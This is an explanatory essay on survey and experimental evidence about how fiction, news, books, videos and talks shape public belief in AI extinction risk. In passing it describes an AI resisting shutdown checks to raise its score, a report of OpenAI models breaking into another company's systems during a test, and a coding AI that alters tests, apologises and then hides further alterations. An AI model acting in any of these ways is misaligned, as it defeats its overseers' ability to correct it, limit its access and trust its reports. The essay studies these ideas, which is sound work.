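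Nader and colleagues did report a link between thinking that entertainment depicts AI realistically and thinking that AI could take over the world. Of the 455 people who agreed that the depictions were realistic, 108 (24%) thought AI could take over, compared with 33 of the 175 (19%) who disagreed. Nader and colleagues call this gap statistically significant, but on these counts alone, chance would produce one at least as large nearly one time in five. Their test may also have included people who neither agreed nor disagreed. Even if the link is real, the belief may have come first, since people who already expect a takeover have good reason to call films about one realistic. The people who found entertainment realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that films spread fear.

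Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of their participants again about six months later. How much science fiction people watched did not, by itself, predict their initial support for AI or any change in that support. Heavy viewers were more likely to name a film or series when asked about AI, but no more likely to mention dangers such as AI taking over.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) reports an earlier experiment with pictures by some of the same researchers. Images of menacing film AIs did not change support for AI on their own. They had an effect only when paired with text, and support was lowest among people who saw them beside a passage about AI as a danger beyond control. Fiction can change attitudes in other settings. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political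 action, including violence. The stories did not reduce trust in politics, although many had assumed they would. A full story probably affects attitudes more than a still picture or a list of titles, but none of the AI studies above had people watch a film.

### Familiar, and easy to dismiss

Fiction could affect belief in two opposite ways. It makes the idea of dangerous AI familiar, so people who later hear a researcher's warning have something to connect it to. It also gives them an easy reason to dismiss the warning, because it sounds like science fiction.

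The evidence for familiarity is fairly good. Besides the students' film titles, it includes a case from New York recounted by Nader and colleagues. After the city's police acquired robot dogs in 2020, many residents thought of "Metalhead", an episode of the series *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people. City council members mentioned the resemblance when they criticized the decision, and the police contract ended in April 2021. The episode gave opponents a quick way to express a concern, though they might well have objected without it.

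People who know science fiction stories about AI do not necessarily believe them. Vicsek and Pinter asked their students separately what they could imagine and what they expected to happen. Most did not treat films as forecasts but thought milder versions of the same problems could become real. They also found bad futures much easier to describe than good ones, for which they tended to offer brief hopes for better healthcare or safer work. This difference matters if people answer surveys with whatever comes to mind, because a detailed picture of disaster is easier to recall than a vague picture of progress.

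Many people also respond to these films with disbelief. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 49% called the *Terminator* films' portrayal of AI unrealistic and 35% called it realistic. The focus group participant who encountered AI through Schwarzenegger took it to be "a fantasy world". Almost all the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality. These findings don't show that films caused the disbelief, because people who doubt that AI is an existential risk for other reasons would also call *The Terminator* unrealistic. Researchers could test whether films have this effect by reminding a randomly chosen half of their participants of *The Terminator*, giving everyone the same argument about AI, and comparing how convincing each half found it.

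If both effects are real, they would partly cancel out in the averages that most studies report. If a film left ten viewers in a hundred more worried and another ten less worried, the average would not change, and a researcher might conclude that the film had no effect. Brewer and colleagues found a hint of such a split. Science fiction fans who followed technology news became more supportive of AI over the six months, while fans who often talked about technology with other people became less so. On a scale from 0 to 4, their model estimated later support at 2.65 for fans who never had such conversations and 1.77 for those who had them regularly. Adding these combinations to the model explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation between people, so they are more a reason for further research than a finding to rely on. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations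 in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research up to 2025, likewise concludes that fiction gives people a frame of reference for AI but that its effects are complex and depend on context.

### What *Terminator 2* gets wrong

In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the American military puts Skynet in charge of its strategic defences. Skynet learns faster and faster, and when it becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then fires nuclear missiles at Russia, because the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in the United States. Its machines hunt the survivors for decades.

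Parts of the film's story match the argument that researchers make, in that people give a system control over something dangerous and it resists being switched off. But in the film the danger depends on Skynet waking up at 2:14, which turns it from a useful tool into an enemy. The researchers' argument requires only a capable system with the wrong goal. In a 2014 essay, "Of Myths and Moonshine", the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the problem is not "spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gave the essay to some of its participants to read as a summary of the concern.

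A system like Skynet could resist being switched off without becoming self-aware. If its developers trained it to intercept as many incoming missiles as possible, and its operators switched it off for checks one day in every hundred, it would miss about one missile in a hundred even if it were perfect while running. Preventing the checks would raise its score from 99% to 100%, so a system that was good enough at planning might find a way to do that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive and it felt nothing about the operators. The score would also ignore whatever the developers forgot to include, such as the airliners in its line of fire. Russell argues more generally in his essay that a system that optimises some quantities will often push the ones left out of its objective to extreme values.

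The film's decades of hunting are misleading too. People would be in danger from a system like this because they could interfere with it or because it was using things they needed to live, not because killing them was a goal in itself. It would also have little reason to start an open war that it might lose. In the film, the survivors can see that they are at war with machines and organise a resistance, but people gradually losing control to a more capable system might not notice until it was too late to resist.

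One member of Nader and colleagues' focus groups, which had watched clips from *Terminator 2*, came close to this argument unaided. The participant thought the more likely disaster was an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way", which would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. The system would not have to be stupid, because it could predict exactly what its makers would object to and still pursue what its training had rewarded.

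It is not clear how many people hold the film's version of the danger. In the same survey, 228 people thought AI could take over the world, but only 87 thought it could feel emotion. So at least 141 of the 228, or 62%, did not think AI could feel emotion. Most of them were therefore not expecting an angry machine, though the survey had no question about whether they expected a self-aware one. People who expect the danger to begin when a machine becomes self-aware may be reassured for the wrong reason by a chatbot that shows no sign of self-awareness.

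## News, books, online video and warnings from AI researchers

Newspapers reported warnings about AI long before 2023, including one from Stephen Hawking in 2014. In the spring of 2023, several came within weeks, from people who had helped to build the technology. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google and began speaking publicly about the danger. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence statement on 30 May. The statement gave no probability, date or explanation of how extinction might happen, so people with quite different views could sign it, and it was short enough for a newspaper to print whole. Within days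 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded that the government was "looking very carefully at this", and YouGov (2023) quoted him alongside its next British survey.

In July 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", a video that acts out a forecast in which AI takes over AI research and, in one ending, kills everyone. It drew millions of views on YouTube. That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. They mean the title literally, and "it" refers to superintelligence. A documentary, *The AI Doc*, opened in American cinemas in late March 2026.

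The warning that probably spread fastest began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread on X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected responses from other researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with Coxon and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had no figure for literal extinction but called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying". Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. By Wednesday night Coxon was on CNN,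 and Hinton was telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was a reasonable estimate.

### Reach and effect

One post in Coxon's thread had 24.1 million views, according to Zeteo, and Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether or not the user reads it, and counts repeat views by the same user. Anyone who saw both posts is counted at least twice, so the two figures don't add up to an audience of 64 million. Even if every view of Coxon's post had come from a different American adult, it would have reached only about 9% of the country's roughly 270 million adults.

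Likes give a rough idea of how many people paid attention, though a reader can take a warning seriously without wanting to "like" it. Coxon's post had about one like for every 200 views, while Hubinger's, which reached more people, had about one for every 700.

Suppose Coxon's 24.1 million views came from 8 million people, half of them American, and the post turned one in ten of those Americans from unconcerned to concerned. (These proportions are invented.) That would be 400,000 people, or 0.15% of American adults, far too few for a poll to detect. If a national poll moves by several points after a post like this, most of the change must come from the television coverage, newspaper reports and conversations that follow it.

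This applies even more to books. A book with 100,000 American buyers directly reaches about one American adult in 2,700, and people who buy a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably already more worried than average. Reviews and interviews reach many more people but give them a few sentences of the argument rather than 200 pages.

### What coverage changes

Agenda-setting is the tendency of news coverage to influence which issues people consider important more readily than it influences their opinions on those issues. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign by asking 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main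 issues were and measuring how much attention local and national news gave to each. The voters' ranking of the issues almost matched their ranking by news coverage, with a correlation of about 0.97. But editors may have been covering what voters already cared about, or events may have influenced both.

Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder dealt with that problem by controlling the news themselves, in experiments published in 1982. For a week, residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched what they believed were ordinary television news programmes. The researchers had added stories about weaknesses in America's defences to one group's version. That group ranked defence sixth out of eight national problems at the start of the week and second at the end. The groups were small, but the researchers had assigned viewers to them at random, so viewers' existing interests could not explain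 the result.

Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White later ran a much larger experiment with real outlets, published in 2017. They persuaded 48 mostly small American news organisations to publish stories on an agreed subject in a randomly chosen week. Over that week, the extra social media posts on the subject came to about 63% of a normal day's total. The balance of opinion in the posts moved about 2 percentage points towards the articles' position. The two results are in different units, but the coverage clearly led people to discuss the subject more, and it changed few people's opinions.

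John Zaller proposed that people answer survey questions from whatever considerations come to mind, which would explain this pattern. A week of headlines about extinction makes one consideration easy to recall without removing the others. If Zaller is right, the effect should fade once the headlines stop, unless something else keeps people thinking about the subject.

People can rank AI high among threats to human survival but low among the issues that decide their vote. In the poll that Jain reported from May and June 2026, 27% of American voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Of those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten left AI out of their top two.

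### Britain from 2016 to 2023

Since 2016, YouGov has asked people in Britain to pick up to three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. That year 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence", and in February 2022 7% did. In early June 2023, just after the Center for AI Safety's statement, 17% chose it. No other cause's share rose over those 15 months, though far more people, 55%, still chose nuclear war.

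Over roughly the same period, the share of Britons who thought a human extinction event was likely in their lifetime stayed at 9–11%. People changed their minds about what might end humanity without becoming more likely to expect it in their lifetime, which is close to what agenda-setting predicts. Respondents to the question about causes only rank the threats, so their answers can change even if nobody thinks extinction is more likely than before.

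In 2023, 64% of Britons wanted the government to have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, 20 points more than a year earlier. This result fits less well than the others, because opinion about what should be done moved further than the ranking did. But it may have been an easy opinion to hold, since 62% also wanted plans for meteorites.

The survey also cannot isolate the effect of the statement, because many people had already tried ChatGPT, or seen a colleague use it, before they read about extinction. When asked for their first thoughts on AI, 52% of Britons mentioned everyday matters such as jobs and society, while 17% mentioned its apocalyptic potential. (This matches the 17% who chose AI from the list of causes only by coincidence.) In December 2025, YouGov found 75% of Britons concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, but that question asked about AI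 directly, so the result does not continue the earlier series.

### American concern since 2023

The longest American series on concern uses YouGov's question about AI ending the human race, first asked on 3 April 2023 (YouGov, 2023). The table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned, with some of the AI news between polls.

| Reading | Concerned | AI news since the previous reading |
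|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | (ChatGPT and the letter calling for a pause had come shortly before) |
| November 2023 | 43% | Hinton's departure from Google, the Center for AI Safety's statement |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | wider everyday use of chatbots |
| March 2025 | 37% | a powerful and cheap Chinese model from DeepSeek |
| June 2025 | 43% | the forecast behind the 80,000 Hours video |
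| March–April 2026 | 45% | the video, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *The AI Doc* |

An earlier question may have influenced the first poll's result. Before being asked about extinction, respondents had answered a question about the proposed pause that mentioned fears of profound risks. YouGov ran the extinction question again that month without the lead-in and added an option for people who thought such an outcome impossible. The total was again 46%, and 10% chose the new option. The order of the questions therefore seems to have mattered little in this case. AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction by the share of people concerned about each.

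YouGov (2023) interviewed 1,989 people in November, and most later polls interviewed about 1,100. With samples of that size, two results must differ by about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall from 46% to 43% during 2023 and the rise from 43% to 45% between June 2025 and April 2026 could therefore both be chance. The 7-point fall to 36% is too large for that. The 36% figure comes from a second-hand report, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, but it is credible because YouGov (2025) found 37% the following March. The rise back to 43% three months later is probably real too, though it is only just outside the margin of error.

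The rest of the survey also changed. The 2023 polls were short, while the later ones covered AI at length. In the latest, YouGov asked about extinction at question 30, after questions about deepfakes, surveillance states and harmful weapons. Those topics would tend to make people more concerned, so the longer questionnaire can't easily explain the fall in 2024. It might have raised the 2026 figure slightly.

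The share of Americans who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 47% in November 2023 to 38% in April 2026, while the share who were unsure rose from 11% to 18%. Some people who once dismissed the idea had apparently become unsure about it, a change that the overall percentage of concerned people does not show. Among those who gave a definite answer, the share who were concerned rose from 48% to 54%.

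The dip in 2024 makes it hard to argue that the warnings of 2023 raised American concern permanently. Concern was at 46% before the Center for AI Safety published its statement and 43% six months later, so the statement had no visible effect on this measure over that period. By the end of 2024 concern had fallen to 36%, 10 points below where it started. However, the series has no reading from before 2023. If only 25% of Americans would have said they were concerned in 2021, much of the effect of the spring 2023 news remained in late 2024, but if the figure was already 36%, none of it did.

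People remembered the idea even while they worried about it less. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI unprompted doubled between April 2023 and December 2025. The Observatory did not run a survey when worry was at its lowest, but nothing in its results suggests that the share fell.

The dip may also have had little to do with extinction. According to Gallup (2026), American attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. They may have improved because people who used chatbots for recipes and emails found it harder to picture them as dangerous. Semafor reports from the same survey that nearly four in ten adults now say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year before. Attitudes turned earlier in YouGov's own surveys, where the share expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.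 Concern about extinction also rose in that half-year, which looks like part of a general souring on AI.

General unease, by contrast, has hardly varied since 2023. The Pew Research Center asks whether people are more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The wariness of AI that grew in 2023 has therefore lasted, even though the fear of extinction fell and then returned.

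The book, the video and the documentary all appeared between YouGov's last two readings, which differ by only 2 points. The documentary had barely opened by the last reading, but the book, a bestseller, and the video, which had millions of views, had been out for months. They did not produce a rise that a poll of 1,100 people could detect. Concern might have fallen again without them, as it did in 2024, but a national survey can't show whether it would have.

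### September 2026

By the time Coxon resigned, pollsters were asking about AI far more often than in 2023, and several published results within weeks. A poll can show that the warnings changed opinion only if it can be compared with an earlier one, preferably from just before the warnings, that asked the same question of the same kind of sample. The 63% in Politico's poll and the 73% in Quinnipiac's are levels of worry measured after the warnings. The Express Tribune described Politico's result as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", which is accurate about the timing but doesn't show that the warnings caused the worry.

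YouGov's extinction question comes closer. Its last result before the warnings was 45%, in April. In results published in September, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives had hardly changed. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, and everyone else answered much as they had in 2023, the national total would be between 47% and 50%. That is 2 to 5 points above April, which could be chance. Some interviews may also have taken place before Coxon posted anything.

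YouGov did report growing worry about AI that month. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers its American poll of 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the week's warnings, covers a British one. The American poll asked how serious AI's risks are, including lost jobs and fraud as well as extinction, so a rise in this general worry would not show that people had accepted Coxon's claim.

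Worry was also growing before September. Over the summer, news broke that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and The National's *AI could kill us all* (2026) described Coxon's message as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry. Unprompted awareness had risen by 10 points since December, to 34% in about August. At that pace, it would have risen by about another 2.5 points by October even if Coxon had kept his job. If an October survey had found 39%, the warnings would account for only about 2.5 of the 5 extra points, which is well within the margin of error for 300 respondents.

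The hardest problem is that another big AI story broke on 8 September, the same day as Coxon's thread. OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The result is evidence for the first step of the argument for existential risk, that AI will become more capable than people. Someone who heard only about the mathematics might reasonably have become more worried, or more hopeful about what AI could do for science.

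When news breaks during a survey, researchers can sometimes estimate its effect by comparing people interviewed the day before with people interviewed the day after. The interviews are so close together that slow trends hardly affect the comparison. But in this case both stories would fall between the two sets of interviews, so the estimated effect of the Coxon thread would include any effect of the mathematical news. An experiment could separate them by showing some people the thread, some the mathematical news, some both and some neither. By mid-September, though, few Americans who followed the news would have entered such an experiment without already knowing about the stories.

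The best available way to answer the national question is probably a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,330 American adults about AI in February and March, and interviewed 1,241 of them again in June and July. Another round after September would show which individuals had changed their answers, and would detect smaller changes than separate samples could. With two separate samples of this size, weighted as Annenberg weights its own, the margin of error on a change is about 5 points. If the same people answer both times and their answers correlate at 0.6, it falls to about 3, because differences between people no longer add noise. Asking them which of the two stories they had heard about would help a little with the problem that the stories share a date, although people who remember hearing about extinction may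 be those who were already worried.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to sell their products, because a technology that might end the world must be very powerful, and customers and investors will pay for power. Frightened governments might also write rules that established companies can afford to follow and new competitors can't. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, and its employees stood to make a great deal of money.

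The researchers who spoke up in September had clearly heard the charge that such warnings are marketing. Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Drake Thomas of Anthropic said "it's not galaxy brained marketing" and that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. Zeteo was sceptical, and asked whether Thomas and his colleagues would really do so once the share sale brought in billions.

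The idea that AI could be dangerous is much older than the AI companies, so the simplest version of the suspicion, that company bosses invented the danger, is wrong. I. J. Good published his argument about machines that design better machines in 1965. In 2009 Katja Grace, who later led the best-known surveys of AI researchers, spent several months with a group in California who were worried about AI, and argued with them because she was not yet convinced. About twenty such people lived in the area. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. When Grace's team ran its first survey in 2016, the median researcher already gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction.

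A more careful critic could accept all of this and still say that companies now make use of an idea they did not invent. The history does not rebut that criticism. Some of the companies' founders came from the circles that first worried about AI, so a fear they sincerely held could later have become part of how they presented their products. An executive can be both sincere and self-interested, and may not know which motive is driving them.

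How people act when a warning goes against their own interests is more informative. Coxon reported that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and are more frightened among colleagues, which is the opposite of what we should expect if the warnings were promotion. That is one man's account, but his own conduct fits it better than it fits the marketing theory, since he gave up his job and accused his employer by name of acting irresponsibly. Hubinger, who kept his job, told millions of people that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, which a company would not normally choose to advertise before a share sale.

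None of this shows that the researchers are right. People who are afraid of AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety and to reply to a thread like Coxon's, so the views of the nine experts in Zeteo's article are not independent. Surveys of researchers in general are a better check, because most respondents have no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. The median estimate was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, although the companies had far more money at stake in 2023.

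## What one article, video, argument or talk changes

National polls cannot separate the effect of one warning from that of everything else in that week's news. Some researchers have therefore asked people how likely AI is to cause human extinction, given them an article, a video, a written argument or a talk, and asked again straight afterwards. The average estimate usually rose, by about 1 to 11 percentage points. However, most of these studies had no comparison group, and almost all participants had probably heard something about dangerous AI before.

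### Articles and videos

In December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory began testing whether news items raise awareness of the risk. It ran ten surveys, each with 50 people recruited through Prolific in the United States and the Netherlands. Everyone in a survey saw the same item, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning, a 500-word explainer from Vox, or a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Before and after seeing it, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause it.

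The Observatory counted people as more aware if they added AI to their second list or ranked it higher than in their first. Between 26% and 64% did so, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. The mean estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles, and women changed their answers more than men.

The 40% is less impressive than it sounds, because people who had just watched a report about AI ending humanity only had to remember it to add AI to their list. It is more surprising that roughly half of all participants must have left AI out both times, since on average 60% did not move it up and only about one in ten had named it beforehand. Some were presumably unconvinced. Others may have taken three other threats more seriously, or repeated their first list to finish sooner.

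In its percentages, the Observatory counted any rise as an effect and any fall as "no effect", the same as no change. A reader objected that the average change would be a fairer measure because it includes the falls, and the Observatory replied that its full paper also reported averages. The rise in the average from 13.5% to 20.3% is therefore the more reliable result, but a few people could produce a rise of that size. If 45 out of 50 people kept their answers and the other five went from 10% to 78%, the average would rise by 6.8 points.

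Nobody answered the questions twice without seeing an item, so the study cannot show how much answers would have changed anyway. Another reader warned that Prolific's American participants are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study with seven newer items and 350 Americans, again 50 per item. This time it also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

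| Item | Named AI for the first time or moved it up | Rise in mean estimate (points) | Rise in mean concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* on stopping AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *Time* article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
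| Fox News article on Geoffrey Hinton | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory attributes these results to trust in the outlets. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys. Trust may be the reason, but the items also differed in content. A government's reply to a worry differs from a scientist's explanation of it, whichever channel broadcasts it. To test the effect of trust, researchers would have to show everyone the same article and change only the name of the outlet.

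With 50 people per item, each percentage in the second column has a margin of error of about 14 points. The gap between *The Economist* and CNN is only two people. The gap between Fox News and the four best items is probably real, since it is based on 300 people, but its cause is uncertain. The article by Barten, the Observatory's director, produced one of the two smallest rises in the mean estimate, so the Observatory does not seem to have tilted the test in its own favour.

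### Eleven short texts

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a test of arguments with almost everything else removed, including the presenter, pictures and music that would accompany them in a news item. Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran the test in 2024 for AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers. They polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave a second estimate.

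Ten of the texts were arguments that AI Impacts has published as lists of a few short steps. In the "second species" argument, for example, humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, AI will in effect be a species with abilities superior to ours, and so AI will dominate us. The eleventh text was a sham, with the same introduction presenting it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its actual argument was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

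In the main round, 20% of people (about 100) raised their estimates, 15% (about 75) lowered them and 65% gave the same answer again. The ten real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 points. If each of the 175 people who changed their answer had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in fifteen, so the evidence that the arguments persuaded people on balance is weak.

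In the first round, by contrast, each argument had counterarguments listed below it, and of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Under the second species argument, for instance, people would have read that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to dominate them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. They did not randomly assign people to the two versions, and 40 is a small sample, but chance alone would seldom produce a split of 21 to 7.

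The counterarguments could have had this effect without being good, because they came last and nothing answered them. They would not have that advantage in a real debate. One well-informed reader of the list called them consistently bad. Another reader suggested adding a reply to each one, to see whether the estimates would rise again.

People rated the sham argument about music the third most compelling of the eleven, although only two texts did worse at raising estimates. All eleven had average ratings between 2 and 3. Grace treats these ratings partly as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a good argument from an irrelevant one. But people may have rated how believable a text was without asking whether it supported the conclusion, and it is quite believable that AI will make a lot of music. Their comments and numbers were also often hard to reconcile. One person gave an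 argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

The most effective of the real arguments were about familiar human problems growing out of control: people with new power making choices that others would find catastrophic, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for anyone to manage. Arguments about AI systems as rivals to humanity came next. But only about 45 people read each text. At the overall rates, nine of them would move up and seven would move down, so repeating the survey could easily change the ranking.

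The appeal to expert opinion did worst, which is awkward for campaigners who rely on it. A reader of the results proposed a good explanation. The expert estimates quoted in the text went no higher than 5%, while participants had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who started at 24% and trusts the experts should lower their estimate. If so, the text did persuade people, but it persuaded them that the risk was lower than they had thought. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement would not have this problem, because it mentions no number.

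AI Impacts relied on participants to say whether they had understood the text. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested comprehension instead. They randomly assigned Americans to one of five reading packets and excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815 people. They used four of the packets to test whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' perceptions, and it made little or no difference. The fifth, called "Doomsday", contained extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks.

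The 97 people who passed the test on the Doomsday packet ended up more negative about AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. They also ended up with less faith in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans could lose control of AI, the topic closest to existential risk. The statements about control were different before and after reading, so one set may have been easier to agree with. Hou and colleagues could have addressed this by comparing these people with readers of the other four packets, who answered the same pairs of questions, but for the Doomsday packet they tested only whether views had changed from before to after.

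### How random movement can look like persuasion

The AI Impacts result shows why the counting method matters. If 100 people behaved as participants did in the main round, 20 would become more worried, 15 would become less worried and 65 would not change. A researcher who calculated percentages as the Observatory did would report that the text had an effect on 20% of people and no effect on 80%, even though that 80% includes the 15 who became less worried. Subtracting those 15 from the 20 gives a net shift towards more worry of 5 people in 100.

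Even if the text had no effect, some people would give a different number the second time because they had forgotten their exact first answer or thought about the question a little differently. If 35 out of 100 people changed their answers at random, about 17 would go up and the rest would go down. The researcher would report an effect on 17% of people, nearly as many as before, though the text had persuaded nobody. If the questionnaire made answers less steady, so that 80 people moved at random, the reported effect would be 40%.

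Random changes in people's answers can't explain the Observatory's figures of 26% to 64%, however, because those came from people's lists of causes, and few people name AI without a reminder. Suppose that 7 in every 100 do so on any given day, and that it is a completely different 7 each time. Then 7 in 100 would name AI for the first time in their second list, compared with 26 in 100 for the least effective item. The articles and videos clearly made people think of AI, though they may only have reminded some of them of something they already half believed.

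### Sliders, buttons and odds

AI Impacts had some people enter their probabilities with a slider, some in a text box and others with buttons marked with ranges. People with sliders changed their answers much more often, in both directions. Probably few of them were changing their minds, since it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. More surprisingly, people with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number, even though one button covered everything from 5% to 25% and many small changes of mind would not have shown up.

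The buttons also led people to give much lower estimates before they had read any argument. Young thinks, and Grace agrees, that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem respectable. People given an empty box don't get that hint, and may write 10% or 20% to mean that something is unlikely but possible.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions of rare events, found a far larger effect of this kind when it surveyed American college graduates. Asked for a percentage, 912 graduates gave a median of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute first gave people ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin toss and 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in ...". The median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller. The examples may have mattered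 as much as the phrase, because the institute introduced both at once.

No argument in any of these studies changed people's answers by anything close to a factor of 600,000. A study that keeps the same answer format throughout can still detect which way people's estimates move, but the size of the change is harder to interpret. Someone whose estimate rises from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 10 million has tripled it, but would type 0% both times if the survey asked for a whole percentage.

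### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him on stage for the next 35, and the audience had the last 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event.

According to *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) in The Tech, the student newspaper of the nearby Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Soares began with an imaginary breed of very clever razor crabs that scientists plan to put in charge of factories and weapons. He argued that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so the systems can end up with drives the developers did not intend. His everyday example was a coding program that, when told to repair faulty code, sometimes alters the tests instead, apologises when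 caught, and then alters them again in a way that is harder to notice. Kestin objected, among other things, that today's models learn from human writing and may therefore be better placed to interpret human values. Soares was there to answer these objections, whereas nobody was there to answer the counterarguments in the AI Impacts survey.

About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys on their phones. The main question, about extinction or severe disempowerment, came from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven probability ranges. In the second survey, 29 chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

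Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change sound much larger. They treated everyone in a range as being at its midpoint, and the median person moved from the 40–60% range to the one above. This method counts a move from 59% to 61% as 20 points and a move from 41% to 59% as zero. The mean, which rose by about 6 points, is a better guide because these errors partly cancel out across 89 people.

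After the event, attendees said how much they had previously heard about the arguments.

| Heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

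Kestin and Soares left the one complete newcomer out of their breakdown, but that person must have moved up, because 29 people moved up overall and the other four groups account for only 28 of them (9, 12, 7 and 0). This may be the only measured first encounter in any of these studies. It involves a single person, who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and may have forgotten an earlier film or headline.

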